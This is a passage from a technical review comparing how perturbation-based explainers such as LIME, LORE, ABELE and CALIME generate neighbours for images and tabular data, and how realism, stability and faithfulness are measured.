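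Lindl and colleagues then ran each method ten times on 100 images. Agreement between the rankings, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged .889 for LIME, .852 for LILI and .723 for LIME-G. They suggest that inpainting lowers agreement because an inpainter's output depends on which other patches are missing, while plain colour makes a removed patch look the same every time. With an inpainter, the same removed patch can look different from one neighbour to the next, and the surrogate has to average over the differences. R-LIME# and C-LIME# share this property, which might account for some of the precision they lost in the 2019 study, but nobody has tested this.

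The two studies may disagree about LIME-G because their versions of LIME used different plain colours. Agarwal and Nguyen's filled every removed patch with the same grey. Lindl and colleagues used a version that filled each patch with its own average colour, a much milder change. Ademi and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They compared seven ways of making neighbours for their hair-colour network, with five runs on each of 80 portraits. Average colour gave the most repeatable explanations, followed by blurring. Grey, black, inpainting and two methods that regenerate the whole portrait were several times less repeatable, with black the worst.

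Average colour was also nearly as realistic as the generated neighbours, so much of the case against plain patches applies only to black and grey ones. On a score where lower means closer to the training data, unaltered portraits got 413, inpainted ones 418, average colour 423, grey 611 and black 717. Tiny photographs of unrelated things such as trucks and frogs scored 640. Black patches also biased the network towards the answer "black hair".

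Realistic neighbours do have some advantages. The explanations that Ademi and colleagues built from regenerated portraits overlapped better with human-drawn masks, though these masks share the weakness of the 2019 reference areas. LILI beat LIME on a test that crops an image to the highlighted region and checks whether the network still recognises it. LILI averaged −1.82 and LIME −1.63 (lower is better), but scores varied widely over the 100 images, and −1.82 was the best of four settings tried on those images. LILI took about 12 seconds per explanation and LIME about 4.

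The better inpainter brought back the problem that Guidotti and colleagues had seen with similar pieces. When Lindl and colleagues masked three rose hips in a photograph, the superpixels left thin slivers of red around the edges, and LaMa used these to paint the rose hips back in. Widening the mask by a few pixels removed the slivers, but widening it too far makes neighbouring patches overlap, so the surrogate can no longer identify which of them mattered. Plain colours can also fail completely. Lindl and colleagues tried eight plain fills on a photograph of a sticking plaster, and LIME did not rank the plaster first with any of them, although LILI did.

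Inpainting makes most sense when it is clear what the picture would look like without the feature. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) cites medical studies that paint out tumours or replace lesions with healthy tissue. It is much less clear what should replace half the patches of a street scene, and LIME routinely generates neighbours with that many patches replaced.

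### Testing with more than one fill

The choice of fill also affects how researchers judge explanations. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), which examines heat maps for detectors of AI-generated pictures, found that the ranking of explanation methods changed when the test filled removed regions with an average colour instead of a blur. Neither fill separated the methods clearly. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) proposes filling the regions with a generative model, and checks whether repainting the most important patches changes the network's answer to its second choice. It repaints at most half the image, because beyond that the generative model often causes this change just by adding another object.

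*Hide and Seek* (2026) avoids relying on a single fill by using seven, including blur, solid black and a shift to the opposite hue. The fills preserve different properties of a patch. Blur keeps its average colour, for example, and a hue shift keeps its brightness. If a region matters under all seven, its importance is unlikely to be an artefact of one fill. The 2019 comparison would be more informative if repeated with several plain fills, including average colour.

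Vision transformers process an image as a set of separate patches, so a patch can be left out altogether. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows examples in which they still classify a picture correctly after some patches are discarded. ResNet-50, an older type of network that needs a complete grid of pixels, misclassified the same pictures when those patches were masked. Guidotti and colleagues had doubted that they would learn much about generating neighbours from other networks, but they were thinking of this older type.

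Discarding patches requires access to the network's internals, which a local explainer for black boxes doesn't have. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) makes the same objection to retraining a network on masked images and proposes a lightweight correction that works with any model. In 2019, Guidotti and colleagues suggested a different approach for future work: turning the image into a vector, altering the vector, and reconstructing a complete new image from it, which would leave no gaps to fill.

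## The 2020 data-agnostic method and the search for realistic neighbours

Once an image has become a vector, a program can alter it in much the same way as a row of a table. In *Data-Agnostic Local Neighborhood Generation*, Guidotti and Monreale (2020) set out to build a single generator for data of any type. They objected that some local explainers use a generator made for one type of data, while others use a general-purpose generator whose effects vary by type. In either case, if an explainer does worse on texts than on tables, it is hard to know whether the neighbours are the cause.

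The 2020 method first transforms the data into a common form. Generative operators, which perturb an instance in specific ways, then produce the neighbours. The paper also proposes a framework for judging neighbourhoods with supervised and unsupervised tests. A supervised test uses labelled cases. For example, Cinquini and Guidotti (2022), in *Causality-Aware Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations*, mixed real and synthetic records and checked how well a classifier could learn to tell them apart. An unsupervised test needs no labels and might measure distances or count outliers. The full text of the 2020 paper is not freely available. The public abstracts report that the neighbourhoods were realistic, compact and dense, but give no details of the operators, datasets or scores.

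### Realistic, compact and dense

A neighbourhood is realistic if its cases resemble real data, compact if they lie close to the instance being explained, and dense if they lie close together. A neighbourhood of real cases is realistic, but there are often too few of them near the instance to make it dense.

Compactness conflicts with realism when the instance is unusual. If a 19-year-old applicant earns 200,000, the close neighbours will be just as unusual, and the typical applicants will be far away. The two aims can also conflict for ordinary people. Giving a 24-year-old a doctorate produces an unlikely record, but also raising the age to 30 produces a more likely one, even though the total change is larger. *P2CE* (2026), a method for generating counterfactuals, relies on the same observation, that a larger change can bring a case back within the range of real data.

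In their 2022 study, Guidotti and colleagues scored neighbourhoods with a measure borrowed from clustering:

$$\text{silhouette}(x)=\frac{d(x,Z_{\neq})-d(x,Z_{=})}{\max\{d(x,Z_{\neq}),\,d(x,Z_{=})\}}$$

Here $d(x,Z_{=})$ is the average distance from the instance to neighbours with its own label, and $d(x,Z_{\neq})$ is the average distance to neighbours with a different label. LOREsa scored .569, SHAP .463, LIME .444 and LORE .408. On *compas*, replacing LOREsa's genetic neighbours with random ones lowered its score from .54 to .14.

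A high silhouette isn't always desirable, though. The applicant in the loan illustration earns 800 and needs just over 900. If the denied neighbours' incomes are 50 away from the applicant's on average and the approved neighbours earn about 1,500, the silhouette is .93. If the approved neighbours earn about 910 instead, it drops to .55, although they locate the threshold much more precisely.

### Measuring the realism of LOREsa's counterfactuals

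The 2022 study took two measures of realism from Guidotti and Monreale's paper and applied them to counterfactual cases. The first is the distance from a counterfactual $x'$ to the nearest real case in a reference set $X$, leaving out the instance itself:

$$\text{MDM}=\min_{\bar{x}\in X\setminus\{x\}} d(x',\bar{x})$$

The second is an outlier score from Isolation Forest, an algorithm that builds many decision trees and records how many splits it takes to separate a case from the rest. Outliers need fewer splits. The study compared LOREsa with a brute-force search and with SOC, which finds counterfactuals by stochastic optimisation. Lower is better in every column:

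| Method | Distance from the instance | Distance to nearest real case | Isolation Forest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOREsa | .093 | .026 | 1.007 |
| LOREsa without merging | .111 | .019 | 1.060 |
| Brute force | .056 | .067 | 1.221 |
| SOC | .170 | .166 | 1.074 |

The brute-force counterfactuals are closest to the instance but more than twice as far from real cases as LOREsa's. *Instance-based Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Classification* (2020) also found that closeness to the original is a poor guide to plausibility. LOREsa may score well partly because it changes so few features, which leaves most of a real person's record intact. Its counterfactuals altered 1.2 or 1.3 features on average, depending on the black box, while SOC's altered between 2.6 and 5.0.

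Among the rival methods, brute force does better than SOC on distance to real cases but worse on outlier scores. The outlier scores are hard to interpret because they must be on a different scale from the standard Isolation Forest score, which cannot exceed 1.

Distance to the nearest real case also has weaknesses. For one defendant, SOC suggested 4.34 prior offences, which is impossible but close to 4. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) points out that the nearest real case may also be an outlier, and instead averages the distance to a sample of real cases with the desired label. Using only cases with that label fixes another problem. LOREsa's reference set contains every label, so a counterfactual for "grant" can score well by resembling someone the bank turned down. But an average favours the middle of a class, which may be empty if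 the class consists of two separate groups.

None of these scores apply to the neighbours LOREsa learnt its rules from. A neighbourhood full of implausible records could still lead to a plausible counterfactual.

### ABELE: generating neighbours in latent space

For images, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2020) pursued realism differently in *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space*, using an explainer called ABELE. They thought neither LIME's altered images nor the collages from their own image study were meaningful pictures.

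ABELE relies on an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and the decoder turns such a list back into an image. The possible lists make up the latent space. A third network, the discriminator, estimates whether a list should decode into a realistic image.

To explain how a black box classified a handwritten digit, ABELE encodes the image's 784 pixels as a list of four numbers. LORE's genetic algorithm then generates neighbouring lists. ABELE rejects those that the discriminator scores below 0.5, decodes the rest into images, and has the black box label the images. It then fits a decision tree to the remaining lists and their labels.

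The tree's rules use latent numbers that people can't interpret, so ABELE shows images that satisfy the rules. For a handwritten nine, these include other nines and "counter-exemplars", such as a nine with a gap in its loop, which the black box classifies as a four. ABELE also produces a heat map by subtracting the generated images with the same label from the original and taking the median difference at each pixel.

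The team tested ABELE on handwritten digits (*mnist*), pictures of clothing (*fashion*) and small colour photographs (*cifar10*). With random forests as black boxes, ABELE was more faithful than LIME on all three datasets. With deep neural networks, LIME was slightly more faithful, although its scores varied much more. The team again scored each explainer on its own neighbours, and ABELE fits a tree while LIME fits a linear model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of realistic neighbours.

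The differences in stability were larger. For deep networks, Guidotti and colleagues divided the change in the heat map by the change in the image, and lower scores are better:

| Dataset | ABELE, similar images | LIME, similar images | ABELE, added noise | LIME, added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *mnist* | .380 | 1.475 | .380 | 1.485 |
| *fashion* | .451 | 1.618 | .455 | 1.616 |
| *cifar10* | .575 | 1.919 | .575 | 1.898 |

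They credit the autoencoder, a type of network that can also remove noise from images. The drawback is that if the encoder discards the noise, ABELE will give nearly the same explanation even when the black box reacts to the noise.

More generally, ABELE can only vary features that the decoder can reproduce. If a classifier relies on a faint watermark that the latent numbers do not capture, no neighbour will show the effect of removing it. The autoencoder also reproduced the test images imperfectly, with a typical error per pixel of 43.6 on *mnist*, 30.2 on *fashion* and 45.1 on *cifar10*. That is between 12% and 18% of the full range if pixel values run from 0 to 255. Because the heat map subtracts decoded images from the original, some of the differences it shows may be reconstruction errors.

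ABELE also needs real images to train on. The team used 8,000 per dataset, none larger than 32×32 pixels, so the results may not carry over to full-size photographs. They left for future work the effects of the number of latent features, the strictness of the discriminator and the type of autoencoder.

A realistic decoder does not guarantee useful neighbours either. Cai, Zimek and Ntoutsi (2021), in *XPROAX*, argue that text explainers have difficulty learning a good local boundary from random points in a latent space, because such points are too sparse when there are many dimensions. ABELE's genetic search addresses part of this problem by looking for neighbours with both labels.

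### CALIME: neighbours that respect dependencies

Changing features independently often produces unrealistic neighbours in tabular data. Cinquini and Guidotti, working without Monreale, give the example of a 24-year-old with a high-school education who is denied a bank loan. LIME may generate a neighbour of the same age with a doctorate, and then identify education as the main reason for the denial. Their method, CALIME, keeps LIME's surrogate but replaces its sampler with one designed to preserve causal relationships between features.

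Cinquini, Giannotti and Guidotti (2023), in *Boosting Synthetic Data Generation with Effective Nonlinear Causal Discovery*, describe how the generator finds these dependencies. It predicts each of two related features from the other. If the prediction errors are independent of the input in only one direction, the generator treats that direction as causal. Testing every combination is feasible only with about seven features or fewer, so the generator first finds features whose values often occur together and tests only those.

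CALIME then changes only features that have no causes in the data, such as age, and recalculates the features that depend on them. Education therefore changes only when age does. The table shows the average distance from a neighbour to the nearest real case (lower is better) and the surrogate's $R^2$:

| Dataset | Distance, LIME | Distance, CALIME | $R^2$, LIME | $R^2$, CALIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
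| *banknote* | .188 | .085 | .657 | .661 |
| *wine-red* | .234 | .092 | .489 | .683 |
| *statlog* | .608 | .487 | .398 | .453 |
| *wdbc* | .340 | .298 | .650 | .726 |

CALIME is better throughout, but its gains in realism aren't proportional to its gains in fit. On *banknote*, the distance fell by more than half and $R^2$ barely changed, while on *wdbc* the distance fell by only 12% and $R^2$ rose by .076. F-LIME, which generates records with a neural network, reduced the distance on *banknote* from .188 to .109, but its $R^2$ of .643 was slightly lower than LIME's.

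The more detailed results also had exceptions. With a neural network trained on *wdbc* and all 30 features, LIME's $R^2$ was .44 and CALIME's was .41. LIME's explanations were at least as stable as CALIME's with up to four features, and less stable with more. CALIME also takes about ten times as long as LIME and handles only continuous features, so it could not use an applicant's occupation.

Respecting dependencies between features can make an explanation less informative. Suppose a black box uses only education, and education rises steadily with age across the neighbours. A linear surrogate can then attribute the prediction to education, to age or to a mixture of the two and fit equally well. LIME's implausible 24-year-old with a doctorate would help show which feature the black box uses, even though it is a poor guide to what happens to real applicants.

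### Neighbours that follow expert knowledge

Realistic neighbours are also uninformative if they all receive the same label, as in the narrow range of incomes in the loan illustration.

Cappuccio, Kathirgamanathan and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating human knowledge for explainable AI*, tested whether more realistic neighbours produce better explanations. Monreale co-edited the journal issue but was not an author. The team used LORE to explain two random forests, one that recognised how fishing vessels were moving and one that predicted COVID-19 levels in Spanish provinces.

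Their generators used hard constraints to exclude impossible cases, such as a vessel whose minimum speed exceeded its median speed. They also used soft constraints, which made some changes more likely than others. For COVID-19, the team estimated from real data how often one weekly level follows another, so that jumps from the lowest level to the highest would be rare. They also had language models write generators from descriptions of the expert knowledge.

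These are the results for the vessels. Energy distance measures how far the neighbourhood's distribution is from that of the training data, and the last column shows the size of the surrogate tree for one example:

| Generator | Distance from the instance | Energy distance | Leaves in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 119.1 | 111.9 | 153 |
| Nearest real cases | 9.7 | 5.1 | 59 |
| Genetic | 6.0 | 12.9 | 39 |
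| Expert rules | 2.2 | 13.6 | 3 |
| Expert rules and genetic | 1.3 | 15.0 | 6 |
| Written by a language model | 11.9 | 8.1 | 5 |

Apart from those of the random generator, more compact neighbourhoods resemble the training data less, except that the nearest real cases and the language model's generator swap places in the ranking. This is partly inevitable, because energy distance compares a local neighbourhood with the whole dataset. On a second measure of the same kind, random neighbours even scored as more realistic than those from the expert rules (.018 against .040, lower is better). On the COVID-19 data, the random generator beat every other synthetic generator on both measures. However, its neighbours' distance from the instance matches the figure for the nearest real cases to four decimal places, so that row may contain an error.

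Cappuccio and colleagues expected better neighbours to yield better explanations, but report that this hypothesis "was not confirmed". The expert rules shortened LORE's explanations, but the team judged that the explanation rules from all the generators were often inadequate, with conditions such as "the level two weeks earlier was not 3" that had little to do with how an epidemiologist would reason. They conclude that domain knowledge is "necessary but insufficient", and attribute this to explainers like LORE, which look for the fewest conditions that separate the classes and ignore how features depend on each other.

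The neighbourhoods may also be responsible. The expert rules kept the vessel neighbours so close to the instance that the neighbours covered only a few of the six types of movement, and the resulting tree used two of the nine features. In the COVID-19 example, the tree had two leaves and used a single feature. A tree that small may miss most of what the black box takes into account. The published trees come from one example per dataset, so it isn't clear how often this happens.
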